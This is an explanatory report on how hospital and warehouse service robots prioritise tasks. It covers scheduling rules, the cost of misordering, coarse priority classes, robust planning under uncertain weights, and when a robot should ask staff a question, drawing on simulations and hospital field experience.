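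A robot may not need a model's judgement to prioritize reported emergencies, because a strict priority order already puts critical requests first. A vision-language model could add more by detecting unreported emergencies, such as the fallen patient whom task weights and side-effect penalties both miss.

*COMMET*'s detection results suggest how hard this would be in practice. The system wrongly reported a conflict in 5% of normal scenes. A robot that checked its surroundings every 1.8 seconds with the same error rate would raise between one and two false alarms a minute, and it would still miss some real conflicts. Waiting for several alarms in a row before stopping may not help much, because successive images of the same corridor are nearly identical and a model that misreads one is likely to misread the next.

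## Do tuned priorities hold up when conditions change?

A robot's priorities are based on one set of situations but have to work in others, whether a designer wrote them or the robot learned them from nurses. A hospital might tune its robots during a quiet summer but need them most in flu season, when beds are parked in the corridors and one lift is out of order. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. The closest tests so far are a warehouse experiment and two hospital simulations. They compare ranking rules without including staff, and the field studies that do include staff don't compare ranking rules.

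### Urgency tags in a warehouse

Alboraei, Groves and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Urgency-aware Robot Swarm Intralogistics using Smart IoT Tags*, put Bluetooth tags on warehouse carriers to broadcast how urgent each item is, from 0 to 9. There is no central planner. Each robot reads the tags around it and picks the carrier with the highest score:

score = urgency × (α + nearness)

Nearness falls from 9 for a carrier beside the robot to 0 for one at least 3.6 metres away. A larger α gives more weight to urgency and less to distance. Multiplying by nearness has roughly the same effect as dividing by duration in Smith's rule, because a robot can fetch a nearby carrier sooner.

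Suppose a robot has to choose between these two carriers:

| Carrier | Urgency | Distance | Nearness | Score, α = 0.7 | Score, α = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, fairly urgent | 4 | 0.6 m | 7.5 | 32.8 | 66 |
| Far, very urgent | 9 | 3.0 m | 1.5 | 19.8 | 94.5 |

The robot chooses the close task when α is 0.7 and the far one when α is 9. The choice changes at an α of 3.3.

When α is 9, nearness can at most double a score, so an item more than twice as urgent as another ranks higher at any distance, which is close to a strict ordering by urgency. When α is 0.7, a carrier of urgency 1 beside the robot scores 9.7 and ranks above a carrier of urgency 9 on the far side of the arena, which scores 6.3.

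Alboraei and colleagues tried three values of α with three robots and seven carriers, first in simulation and then in a laboratory arena 3.75 metres square. For comparison, some robots ignored the tags and took the nearest carrier. The main measure was priority alignment. At a 10% cut-off, for example, this is the share of the most urgent 10% of carriers that were among the first 10% delivered. The score is the average of these shares for cut-offs from 5% to 50%. An order unrelated to urgency would score roughly 0.3.

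| Priority alignment | Nearest first | α = 0.7 | α = 3 | α = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (100–101 runs each) | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Real robots (15–17 runs each) | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The best setting in simulation was 9, but on real robots it was 0.7. The first setting seems to have been overfitted to the simulator, much as the rewards in the toy experiment were overfitted to a learning method. Alboraei and colleagues suspect that the simulator left out problems that matter on a real floor, such as robots crowding around the same urgent carrier or misjudging their own positions.

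The two tests also differed in whether urgency changed over time. In the simulation, a carrier's urgency grew while it waited, up to the maximum of 9, but in the physical trials it stayed fixed. Once several simulated carriers have waited long enough to approach 9, their urgencies hardly differ, and only a large α lets such small differences outweigh distance. The real carriers' urgencies stayed spread across the whole scale, so a small α may have been enough to separate them. This could explain the reversal without crowding. A simulation with fixed urgencies would help distinguish the two explanations.

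Chance may have contributed too. On the real robots, the 95% interval was 0.54 to 0.74 for an α of 0.7 and 0.46 to 0.62 for an α of 9. The intervals overlap, as they do in the simulation, and the study doesn't test the settings against each other. The evidence that reading the tags helps at all is much stronger. With α at 0.7, alignment on the real robots rose by 0.22, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.38. In simulation, all three settings beat the nearest-first rule.

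The effect on lateness is less clear, partly because of how the study measures it. In the physical trials, a carrier of urgency 9 counts as already 240 seconds late at the start, and a carrier of urgency 0 as not late at all. Suppose the robots deliver one of each, at 60 and 180 seconds. If the urgent one goes first, the two are 300 and 180 seconds late. If it goes second, they are 420 and 60 seconds late. The average is 240 seconds either way, so average lateness can't show whether the robots delivered urgent carriers first. The measured average stayed between 258 and 263 seconds under all four rules.

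The 95th-percentile delay, which only the slowest 5% of deliveries exceed, does depend on the order. It fell from 424 to 386 seconds with α at 0.7, but with so few runs the drop could easily be due to chance. In simulation, it fell by about 12% with α at 9, the largest drop, while average lateness rose by about the same percentage.

The setting of 0.7 also worked for larger simulated fleets:

| Fleet | Priority alignment, nearest first | Priority alignment, α = 0.7 | Change in 95th-percentile delay | Change in deliveries |
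|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 robots, 10 carriers | 0.39 | 0.55 | −5.2% | −9.4% |
| 10 robots, 20 carriers | 0.30 | 0.45 | −10.2% | 0 |
| 20 robots, 40 carriers | 0.33 | 0.50 | −11.8% | −0.7% |

For the smallest fleet, every change except the one in alignment could be due to chance. A larger fleet probably gives up less because some robot is usually close to the urgent item. The value chosen for three robots still helped with twenty, but nobody checked whether another value would have helped more.

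The team left out a few physical runs that ended in hardware faults, such as docking accidents. That makes sense for comparing scoring rules, but a warehouse would have to deal with such faults.

### A scheduler for a Boston hospital

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts* tests its planner on a much larger problem. In a simulation, the researchers replayed 93,072 real nursing requests from four floors of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The requests cover 168 floor-days, each from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., in weeks with unusually high, typical or unusually low demand. Each simulated floor had six robots for taking vital signs and three for delivering medication.

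When a robot becomes free, the software lists up to 20 jobs it could take next, plus the option of waiting. For each option, it simulates the next hour 20 times with different guesses about which requests will come, then picks the option with the least expected delay. The guesses come from a model trained on past requests. If they turn out to be wrong, the software gives later guesses less weight:

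trust = 0.05 + 0.95 × exp(−4a − b)

Here a is a running score for predicted requests that never came, and b is one for requests that came slightly earlier or later than predicted. A predicted request counts for about 18% of a real one if a is 0.5 and b is 0, and about 63% if a is 0 and b is 0.5. The penalty is larger for requests that never came because they can make the planner hold a robot back unnecessarily. Unpredicted requests don't lower the trust, since they count in full as soon as they arrive.

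The software can also take back jobs that a robot has accepted but not started. It does this when a new request has less time to spare before its deadline than any of them. It returns the less pressing jobs to the queue and plans again.

In the high-demand weeks, the median 95th-percentile delay was about 10% lower than with the other methods, and the median average delay was about 5% lower. The 95th-percentile delay was also about 5% lower in medium-demand weeks and 7% lower in low-demand weeks.

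A simple queue completed every request within its time window, as did the new planner. The queue took requests in the order they arrived and sent whichever suitable robot could get there soonest. Only two of the eight methods compared missed any requests, and they missed 28 of the 36,948 in the high-demand weeks. The researchers had sized the fleet to handle demand on nearly all of the past days they examined, so there was usually a spare robot. A hospital that only wants every request done on time could use a simple queue with enough robots.

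The researchers also switched the two adaptive parts on and off. These are the average delays in seconds:

| Version of the planner | High demand | Medium demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 49.25 | 34.23 | 25.65 |
| Adjusting trust only | 49.39 | 33.70 | 25.17 |
| Taking back jobs only | 46.78 | 32.18 | 24.36 |
| Both | 46.01 | 31.88 | 24.28 |

In the high-demand weeks, the full planner saved 3.24 seconds per request, and taking back jobs alone saved 2.47. Adjusting trust in the forecasts alone made performance very slightly worse. Combined with taking back jobs, it saved another 0.77 seconds in the high-demand weeks and 0.08 in the low-demand weeks. Most of the gain from adapting therefore came from changing plans when real requests arrived, which doesn't require a better estimate of how reliable the forecasts are.

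Every version in this table used forecasts, so the table doesn't show whether the planner would have done as well without them. A version that took back jobs but didn't use forecasts would have been a useful comparison. One of the other methods, which sent idle robots towards predicted requests, did worse than the full planner. Acting directly on a forecast seems riskier than using it to compare plans.

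All requests counted equally in these results, so a minute's delay to an antibiotic added as much to the total as a minute's delay to a vitamin tablet. Clinical importance could affect the results only through each request's time window. The study is good evidence about coping with changes in demand, but it didn't test weights like those in the ward example.

The changes in demand were also fairly mild. The high-demand weeks had 46% more requests than the low-demand ones, but all of them came from one hospital over about twelve months. The simulated robots never failed, got lost or took longer than planned. They were also far busier than the delivery robots in Moscow, averaging about 62 requests each in 12 hours. Measuring temperatures is a different job from delivering parcels, but a robot with 62 requests has many more chances to put them in the wrong order.

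The planner typically took about two minutes to decide, which was acceptable in the simulation because requests arrived five minutes before a robot could start on them. If the ward robot instead stood still for two minutes while the software planned the four requests, whose weights add up to 35, the delay would add 70 weighted minutes. Smith's rule saves only 16 weighted minutes compared with taking the highest weight first. The researchers expect that running the simulations in parallel would make the planner faster.

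### Ranking requests between operating rooms

Clinical importance does enter directly into a scoring rule for operating wings, where several surgical teams may share a few robots. Bernhard (2024), in *Fleet Management for Mobile Service Robots Within the Operating Room Wing*, a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich, calls the rule ANTS-OR. It adds up three things:

score = w₁ × emergency level + w₂ × rank + w₃ × waiting time

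The emergency level is 2 if a patient's life is in danger, 1 if a delay would harm the patient and 0 for routine work. The requester's rank ranges from 0 for students and apprentices to 6 for attending physicians. Bernhard includes rank because surgical teams rely on their chain of command when time is short. The waiting term keeps routine requests from waiting forever.

In one of Bernhard's examples, w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 1. An attending surgeon who needs blood for a severe bleed scores 3 × 2 + 6 = 12, and a resident who needs suture material scores 3, so the surgeon rightly goes first. But with the same weights, an attending surgeon's routine request and a medical student's request when a patient's life is in danger both score 6, so whichever had waited longer would go first. Setting w₁ above 6 would fix this for requests that have waited equally long, because a difference in rank adds at most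 6.

Bernhard compared the rule with first come, first served in a simulation of six operating rooms, each with three operations in a day. There were only four robots, two fewer than the thesis recommends, so that requests would often have to compete. These are the average times before a robot started on a request, with medians in brackets:

| Emergency level | First come, first served | ANTS-OR |
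|---|---|---|
| Life in danger | 491 s (169 s) | 169 s (44 s) |
| Harm if delayed | 472 s (146 s) | 429 s (152 s) |
| Routine | 470 s (146 s) | 833 s (370 s) |

Robots started on the most urgent requests more than five minutes sooner on average, while routine requests waited about six minutes longer. Waits for the middle group hardly changed. The whole day's work took 10 minutes longer, or 1.5%. In a shortage like this one, even three coarse emergency levels can make a big difference to how long requests wait.

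The simulation doesn't show whether real teams would label their requests correctly. Bernhard suggests estimating the emergency level from the patient's vital signs, from software that follows the operation, or from signs of stress in the team. The simplest option is to let the team state it, which Bernhard considers the most reliable if nobody exaggerates, but the history of the STAT label suggests that people would. The rule also can't compare two patients who are both in danger, and Bernhard proposes leaving such cases to a person.

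The robots in this test drove at 1.2 metres per second, which Bernhard expects to be hard to achieve safely in a crowded operating room. In another simulation, six robots had batteries that lasted for 20 minutes of driving. Compared with robots that never had to recharge, the limited battery made the day 6% longer at 1.2 metres per second but 72% longer at 0.3. The slower robots spent more time driving, so they had to recharge 336 times instead of 38. If a hospital tuned its priorities for the fast robots and then had to slow them down, the delays from recharging would be a much bigger problem than the order of its tasks.

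Even without any labels, letting each robot group up to five requests into one trip cut the average driving time per task from 29.3 to 13.8 seconds. The software built these routes with a simple rule that always picks the next step that looks best. With trips of up to eight requests, the routes took 7% longer on average than the best possible ones, but planning them took at most 39 milliseconds, while searching for the best routes took up to two and a half hours.

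Grouping can work against the priorities, though. A robot that starts a trip with two emergency requests and six routine ones might finish the emergency work later than it would have on a shorter trip. Bernhard suggests splitting such trips in two, but leaves the method for future work.

### The same robot on different wards

A ranking rule can also fail because of how the people around the robot work. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, observed staff at a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. Staff on the post-partum wards, where mothers stay after giving birth, made the robot part of their routine. Staff on the medical wards resisted the same robot, so the difference had to come from the wards.

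Staff on the medical wards had little tolerance for interruptions and felt that the robot demanded more of them than it gave back. Their corridors were also busier and more cluttered, so the robot broke down more often. In *A robot as a co-worker?*, a summary of the study, Boinot adds that critical situations were less common on the post-natal unit and that staff there had fewer tasks to juggle. Someone there was always available to load the linen.

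A weight per minute of delay doesn't capture this, because an earlier delivery always scores better, whatever the nurse is doing. Suppose the robot arrives with linen while a nurse is preparing the antibiotics, and unloading takes her one minute. Because a minute's delay to the antibiotics counts 20 times as much as a minute's delay to the linen, the robot should wait up to 20 minutes for her to finish if it has nothing else to do. On a quiet ward, where somebody is standing by to unload, it should go straight in. The robot may therefore need to behave differently on the two wards even if staff on both wards agree on how much linen matters.

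However, the robot would have to know that she was busy. Gombolay and colleagues noted in their labour-ward study that hospital robots worked without any understanding of patients' condition, and that somebody had to assign and schedule each task. This can add considerably to the charge nurse's workload, especially on fast-paced wards. A hospital could let each ward set its own delivery times or choose a place where the robot can leave things without calling anyone. Boinot similarly recommends designing the robot around the culture of the unit that will use it.

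These observations are nearly two decades old, and robots have improved. Aethon, which makes the robot, was already using the findings to improve its design, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*. Better navigation could reduce breakdowns in cluttered corridors, but it wouldn't give a nurse more time to unload linen during an emergency.

### When nurses stop sending blood samples

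In a recent case, nurses at Good Samaritan Hospital in Washington state stopped sending blood samples by robot because they didn't trust it to reach the laboratory in time. The hospital is part of MultiCare, a group of 13 hospitals that brought in Moxi robots in 2023 and had 14 at the peak of the trial. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* describes how the robots at Good Samaritan lost their way, got stuck at lifts and eventually needed a person to walk with them. One nurse said that she and her colleagues used Moxi to send sweets to other floors more than for anything else.

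Good Samaritan gave up its robots in July 2024, and Tacoma General, another MultiCare hospital, gave up its own in August 2025. Managers at Tacoma General told staff that the robots had not been used much. *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* adds that administrators found the robots made no financial sense.

By then a better ranking rule could have done little, because the robot was no longer getting the urgent errands. Nurses had adopted their own priority rule and sent anything important by hand or through the hospital's pneumatic tubes. A count of completed deliveries can hide this. Diligent Robotics says its robots have completed over 1.3 million tasks, but that figure doesn't show how many were important or what staff chose not to send.

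MultiCare's experience may not be typical. Children's Hospital Los Angeles uses the same kind of robot heavily, and Diligent's chief executive said the early work at MultiCare had helped the company improve how its robots use lifts. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had used Moxi. Five said they were still using it and the other nine didn't reply, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. Some of MultiCare's nurses also had reasons to dislike the robots that were unrelated to deliveries. The robots arrived during contract negotiations in which nurses were asking for more staff, and one nurse said it felt as if the hospital would rather spend money on machines.

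When a robot makes a delivery for a nurse, even on time, the nurse may lose a chance to notice a patient in trouble. Ross Koppel, who studies medical informatics at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that a nurse walking down a corridor may see a patient gasping or a dangerous reading on a monitor. The weights for antibiotics and linen don't include this loss.

Keeping the robots running takes staff too. Diligent kept engineers at MultiCare's hospitals for an extended period. ChristianaCare's *charting nurse led innovation* describes a three-year trial in which the Delaware health system shared three robots among more than 80 inpatient units. The team running the trial, which included nurses, pharmacists, IT staff and building managers, set up a system to monitor the robots in real time. With so few robots for so many units, the choice of which unit gets one first probably matters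 a good deal, but a robot stuck at a lift also affects many more people.

None of these hospitals tried two ranking rules on the same ward, so their experience can't show whether fine weights would have worked better than coarse classes. It does suggest which changes a simulation ought to include. Suppose that each of the four tasks in the ward example has a one in ten chance of taking an extra hour because the robot gets lost. This adds 6 minutes to the expected duration of every task and changes the best order:

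| Expected weighted minutes | Spill first | Antibiotics first |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never gets lost | 516 | 532 |
| One task in ten takes an extra hour | 936 | 880 |

When mopping is expected to take 10 minutes instead of 4, the spill's ratio falls from 2 to 0.8, while the antibiotics' ratio falls only from 1.67 to 1.11. A planner that still uses the old durations therefore puts the tasks in the wrong order, even though all four weights are correct. Updating the durations would save 56 weighted minutes, but the total would still be 364 higher than for a robot that never gets lost.

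## How finely should priorities be tuned?

A hospital could spend months interviewing nurses and arguing over whether a spill should get a weight of 7 or 8. This work helps only if it changes the order in which the robot does its tasks, and many changes of order make little difference. For a fixed queue, one can calculate exactly how much worse a wrong order is than the best one.

### The misordering loss

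Suppose task 1 should come right before task 2, but the robot does them the other way round. By the proof of Smith's rule, this adds w₁p₂ − w₂p₁ to the total. One can get from the best order to any other by reversing neighbours one pair at a time, without reversing any pair twice. The extra weighted minutes, or misordering loss, are therefore a sum over every pair in the wrong order:

misordering loss = Σ |w₁p₂ − w₂p₁|

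The formula uses the true weights and durations. Lindermayr and Megow (2022) use the same sum in *Permutation Predictions for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling* to measure how bad a predicted order is. In their problem the weights are known and the durations are not, but the formula works whatever caused the mistake in the order.

The ward example has six pairs:

| Pair, in the right order | Loss if reversed |
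|---|---|
| Spill, antibiotics | 16 |
| Spill, sample | 24 |
| Antibiotics, sample | 48 |
| Sample, linen | 54 |
| Spill, linen | 76 |
| Antibiotics, linen | 188 |

Now suppose the antibiotics' true weight is 20 but the designer writes something else:

| Weight used for the antibiotics | Where they go | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | First | 16 |
| 15 | Second, as they should | 0 |
| 10 | Third, after the sample | 48 |
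| 1 | Last | 236 |

Any weight between 12 and 24 gives the best order. Above 24 the loss stays at 16, because the antibiotics can't move further forward. In this queue, rating them too high is much safer than rating them too low.

The same isn't true of the linen. With a weight of 19 instead of 1, it would go ahead of both the antibiotics and the sample, at a loss of 242. Most of that loss comes from putting the linen ahead of the antibiotics, the same pair as before. A designer can reverse that pair by underrating the serious task or by overrating the trivial one, and staff who mark everything STAT overrate the trivial one.

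In the formula, the loss from ordering a pair of tasks wrongly is p₁p₂ times the difference between their ratios of weight to duration, so swapping tasks with similar ratios does little harm. In a long queue with evenly spread ratios, halving the errors in those ratios roughly halves both the number of wrongly ordered pairs and the average loss per pair. The total loss therefore falls to about a quarter, which means the first rough corrections bring most of the benefit.

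Wrong weights can also do only limited damage. Ayalon and Cohen's bound for wrong durations applies to them too, because swapping each task's weight with its duration and reversing the order leaves the total unchanged. If the only mistake is to halve the antibiotics' weight, the total can be at most 41% above the best possible, and on the ward it is 9% above.

So the errors to look for are large ones in the ratings of serious tasks. If such a task is rare, the hospital may not notice the error in its averages. Suppose sepsis antibiotics appear in one queue in a hundred. Rating them at 1 adds only 2.4 weighted minutes to the average queue, which a manager could easily overlook, but each affected patient waits 16 minutes longer. Reviewing rare, serious requests by hand would probably catch more of these errors than another round of tuning on ordinary days.

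### Travel, deadlines and new requests

The formula assumes that each task takes the same time wherever it falls in the order. A one-minute detour can delay all four tasks, whose weights add up to 35, so it can change the comparison between two orders by up to 35 weighted minutes. That is enough to put the antibiotics before the spill, as in the earlier travel example, but not enough to justify leaving the antibiotics until last. On a ward where detours take five minutes, though, the route could matter more than all but the largest errors in the weights.

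When tasks have deadlines, an order that scores worse by the formula can be better. Halving the antibiotics' weight gives the order spill, sample, antibiotics, linen. This is also Jackson's order for the deadlines used earlier, and it meets all of them, while Smith's order misses one. A gross error that puts the antibiotics last is still a mistake, because they arrive at minute 32 and miss their deadline of minute 30.

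New requests are a more serious problem for the idea that moderate errors are harmless. If the antibiotics have a weight of 10, each sample request that comes in before the robot fetches them goes ahead of them and adds another 48 to the loss. Three more requests bring the loss to 192. With a weight of 1, each new linen request also goes ahead and adds 188, and the antibiotics might not leave the pharmacy all morning. A maximum waiting time for medicines would prevent this without anyone having to find the right weight.

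### How many classes are enough?

Coarse classes are a deliberate way of getting the weights slightly wrong. Here the planner gives every task in a class the same weight but still divides by the task's duration:

| Classes | Resulting order | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One class for everything | Spill, sample, linen, antibiotics | 236 |
| Urgent 10 (antibiotics, spill, sample), routine 1 (linen) | Spill, sample, antibiotics, linen | 48 |
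| Critical 20 (antibiotics), routine 1 (the rest) | Antibiotics, spill, sample, linen | 16 |
| Critical 20, urgent 7 (spill, sample), routine 1 | Spill, antibiotics, sample, linen | 0 |

Going from one class to two removes most of the loss. But one of the two-class schemes loses three times as much as the other, and the only real difference between them is which tasks are in the top class. The perfect score for three classes is partly luck, since a middle weight of 6 instead of 7 would put the antibiotics ahead of the spill and lose 16.

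Chen and Dong (2021), in *Scheduling with Service-Time Information*, found much the same for queues in which requests keep arriving. They treat every minute of waiting as equally bad, so their two classes simply separate quick tasks from slow ones. These are the average numbers of requests waiting or under way when nobody interrupts a task:

| Rule | Busy 85% of the time | Busy 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
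| First come, first served | 5.67 | 19 |
| Two classes | 3.43 | 8.19 |
| Shortest task first | 2.86 | 5.95 |

Two priority classes achieve about 80% of the possible improvement at either load. Chen and Dong conclude that further classes would add little. Their conclusion seems a bit strong for the busier queue, where sorting the tasks fully would shorten the remaining wait by 27%.

The dividing line between the classes also matters. The lower class contains only the slowest 16% of tasks at the first load and the slowest 6% at the second. Putting a quick task in the lower class by mistake is worse than putting a slow one in the upper class. The rule also works with very little information. In one simulation, a forecast that explained just 3% of the variation in task durations still cut the average queue by more than half.

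Economists have studied customers whose waiting costs differ, a situation closer to the ward's. *Coverage, Coarseness, and Classification* compares a planner who wants the greatest total benefit with a firm that wants the most revenue. Both do well with two priority levels, but they put different customers in the upper one. Nazerzadeh and Randhawa (2018), in *Near-Optimality of Coarse Service Grades for Customer Differentiation in Queueing Systems*, also find that a few grades of service come close to the best possible result. Both studies assume that the cost of waiting grows steadily, so they don't show whether a few levels are enough when a sample can suddenly become worthless.

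### When is fine tuning worth the trouble?

The case for finer weights is strongest when robots are scarce, because more requests wait at once. A single request needs no ranking, but four form 6 pairs that could be put in the wrong order, and ten form 45. The Moscow robots would seldom have enough requests waiting for it to matter whether they used two priority classes or twenty.

Demand also has to be stable enough for the weights to remain correct. In the warehouse experiment, the best setting in simulation wasn't the best on real robots. In the Boston simulation, most of the gain from adapting came from changing plans when real requests arrived. A laboratory run at the same hour every day is a better candidate for fine tuning than a ward whose patients change every week.

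Finally, somebody has to measure the harms, and Dawes (1979) shows in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that this can take a lot of data. Researchers at the University of Oregon used test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how faculty would later rate 111 graduate students. Weights fitted to half the students gave predictions that correlated 0.38 with the ratings. Putting the three measures on a common scale and adding them with equal weights raised the correlation to 0.48. The admissions committee's judgement correlated 0.19 with the ratings.

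Dawes attributes this to a "flat maximum": many weights near the best ones give nearly the same predictions. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample. By his rule of thumb, they start to predict better than equal weights only with 15 to 20 observations per measure. His examples fit this fairly well. With 90 students and ten measures, equal weights scored 0.60 and fitted weights 0.57. With 861 psychiatric patients and eleven measures, fitted weights scored 0.46 and equal weights 0.34.

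A hospital would struggle to collect that much data. At their 2026 rate, the six Moscow robots would make about 18,000 deliveries a year. If one in a thousand led to a recorded harm, the hospital would have 18 cases a year, roughly enough to fit one weight.

A ward robot still needs different weights for different tasks, since equal weights put the antibiotics last and lose 236. Dawes combined several measures of the same person, much as Bernhard's operating-room rule combines emergency level, rank and waiting time. He also needed people to pick the right measures and know whether a higher value on each was better or worse. The weights on the ward span a factor of 20, and somebody has to supply at least a rough estimate of those differences.

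Simple weights can also help when people disagree. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. Policymakers couldn't agree on how to weigh stopping power against the risks of injury to the person shot and to bystanders, so researchers gave the three equal weight. This led to a bullet that did better on all three counts than the one in use. However, all but eight bullets were beaten by some other bullet on both effectiveness and harm, so ruling those out settled much of the choice. A hospital could likewise rule out the clearly worse plans before arguing about weights.

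### Planning for weights that may be wrong

The planner can choose an order that still works well if some of the weights are wrong, instead of finding better weights. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a way to do this without assuming that every uncertain number takes its worst value at once. The designer gives each uncertain number a range and decides how many of them, Γ, may take their worst values together. The price of robustness is how much worse the chosen plan is than the best plan if every number turns out as estimated.

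Suppose any weight on the ward might really be double the written figure. These are the worst possible totals for two orders, with the sample third and the linen last in both:

| Number of weights that may double (Γ) | Spill first | Antibiotics first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 516 | 532 |
| 1 | 836 | 772 |
| 2 | 968 | 904 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,032 |
| 4 | 1,032 | 1,064 |

A planner that guards against one or two wrong weights takes the antibiotics first. This adds 16 weighted minutes if the original weights are right, but saves 64 if the antibiotics should have a weight of 40. This order fits the objection of the nurse who didn't want the robot mopping while a patient with sepsis waits. A planner that guards against errors in all four weights at once returns to the original order, because doubling every weight leaves their ratios unchanged.

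Minimax regret uses a different standard. A plan's regret in a given situation is its total minus the best total anyone could have achieved there, and the planner picks the order whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose the antibiotics could have any weight from 1 to 20, and the other weights are certain:

| Order | Regret if the weight is 1 | Regret if it is 20 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics second | 68 | 0 | 68 |
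| Antibiotics third | 2 | 48 | 48 |
| Antibiotics last | 0 | 236 | 236 |

The planner puts them third. It doesn't use the probability of each weight, which helps when nobody knows those probabilities but wastes information when somebody does. If the weight were 20 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise, putting them third would lose 43.4 on average, against 6.8 for putting them second. Someone also has to choose the range of possible weights. If the weight could be as high as 40, the planner would put them second.

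A computer can check every order of a short queue, but the problem gets harder with many tasks. Wu and Wang (2022), in *Minimising weighted completion time on a single machine under uncertain weights*, study how hard it is and how closely one can approximate the NP-hard versions. Kasperski and Zieliński, in *A 2-approximation algorithm for interval data minmax regret sequencing problems*, prove that a simple shortcut, planning with the midpoint of every range, gives at most twice the smallest possible worst regret when weights are equal and durations are uncertain. Exchanging weights and durations, as before, extends the result to uncertain weights when all the tasks take equally long.

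A guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. Lindermayr and Megow blend a predicted order with a method that works on all jobs at once. If the robot spent a fifth of its effort on the second method, its total would be at most 1.25 times the best with a perfect prediction, and at most 10 times the best with a terrible one. On the ward, even the worst of the 24 orders is only 1.79 times the best. The second method also doesn't suit the robot, which can't carry the linen and the antibiotics in opposite directions at the same time.

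### Good behaviour that doesn't depend on the weights

All of these methods choose an order for the same four jobs, but some of the best things a robot can do aren't among those four.

One useful habit is to avoid leaving a hazard behind. Suppose the ward robot carries a wet-floor sign that takes 30 seconds to place beside the spill and halves the danger. The robot places the sign, fetches the antibiotics, mops, and then does the remaining tasks. Placing the sign delays every task by half a minute, but the total is 485.5 weighted minutes, about 30 less than the best order without a sign. The sign is worth using if it removes more than about a quarter of the danger. The robot can also mark the wet patch before leaving if a critical request interrupts its mopping.

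Another option is to prefer steps that someone can undo. A robot that finds a folded note on the floor can put it in a tray for staff to check instead of throwing it away. If the note was rubbish, staff lose a few seconds. This isn't a complete safety rule, because moving a patient's call button is easy to undo and still dangerous. But it gives people time to correct a mistake, and it is simpler than assigning a severity to every scrap of paper.

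The robot also needs a safe way to give up. Take the earlier example in which the robot gets lost for an hour on one task in ten. Suppose it instead moves out of the way after five minutes and calls a porter, so that the whole problem lasts 15 minutes instead of 60:

| Expected weighted minutes | Spill first | Antibiotics first |
|---|---|---|
| Lost for an hour | 936 | 880 |
| Calls a porter after five minutes | 621 | 619 |

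Choosing the right order saves 56, and calling for help saves another 261. After that, the order hardly matters. These figures exclude the porter's time, which the hospital would have to provide for one task in ten.

Walker, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Desiderata for Planning Systems in General-Purpose Service Robots*, ask for robust fallback methods of this kind. They also warn that a robot can't count on a reliable network connection, so its fallback shouldn't depend on a distant server. A robot stuck in a lift may be unable to call anyone, in which case someone has to notice it is missing.

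Current planners are not very good at stopping at the right time. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) tested three planners on seven household tasks in 1,350 simulated runs. In some runs, an object had moved or was missing. The best planner fully completed 45.3% of its runs. When an object was missing, this planner sometimes kept returning to places it had already searched. Another planner sometimes stopped at the end of its list of steps even though the task wasn't finished.

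Muriki and colleagues would rather have the robot search the plausible places, report what is missing and do the rest of the job. All three planners ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, which did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in the hygiene tests described earlier, so a stronger model might do better. Two of the three planners scored higher with an outdated memory of the house than with a correct one.

### What is an answer worth?

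Sometimes the easiest way for the robot to get a weight right is to ask. Suppose it can't tell whether the antibiotics are for a patient with sepsis (a weight of 20) or are a routine dose (a weight of 1), and it gives sepsis a probability of 0.2. The average weight is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8, so the order with the lowest expected total puts the antibiotics after the sample and before the linen.

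If the patient has sepsis, that order loses 48 weighted minutes. If not, the linen should have gone ahead of the antibiotics, and the loss is 2. With a 20% chance of sepsis, the average loss is 0.2 × 48 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.2 weighted minutes. A correct answer would prevent this loss, so the robot should ask if the interruption loses less than 11.2 weighted minutes.

The nurse's time can be valued in the same unit. If the question delays her while she is preparing antibiotics for another patient with sepsis, each minute of delay counts as 20, so the question is worth asking only if she can answer within about 34 seconds. If she is folding linen, she could take up to 11 minutes to answer. Mopping comes first whatever she says, so the robot can send the question and spend the next four minutes on the spill.

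An answer is worth most when it is likely to change the plan. Its value rises to nearly 29 when the probability of sepsis is about 58%, then drops to 3.4 at 95%, when the robot would put the antibiotics second anyway. If the choice were between weights of 15 and 20, the answer would be worth nothing, however uncertain the robot was, because both give the same order.

People also give vague or mistaken answers. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, include this in a rule for a robot arm that has failed at a task and must decide whether to act on its own diagnosis. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are:

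- Act: 11 − 10p
- Ask: 6 − 1.5p

The robot should ask if p is below about 0.59. If the penalty for asking a question is 1, the threshold rises to 0.82, and if the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

Six small open models didn't follow anything like this rule in simulation. Some asked every time, however large the penalty for asking, while another asked in 19% to 29% of cases even when the penalty was small. The models' stated confidence didn't predict whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend deciding whether to ask based on measured accuracy and explicit penalties. A hospital could do this without a better model, by recording how often the robot is right about each kind of request.

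A robot should check its own sensors before it interrupts anyone. When an object slipped from the gripper, the camera images showed little about why, but a classifier using the arm's force readings identified the cause 98.6% of the time. Four of the six models also beat simple guessing when given these readings as a few lines of text. On the ward, a robot might similarly look up the order in the pharmacy system first.

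The wording of the answer also matters. When the simulated person described what had happened in everyday language instead of using the exact terms on the robot's list, one model's success rate fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%. Nurses are unlikely to memorise the robot's vocabulary, so a question they answer by pressing one of two buttons may be safer than a conversation.

### Too many questions

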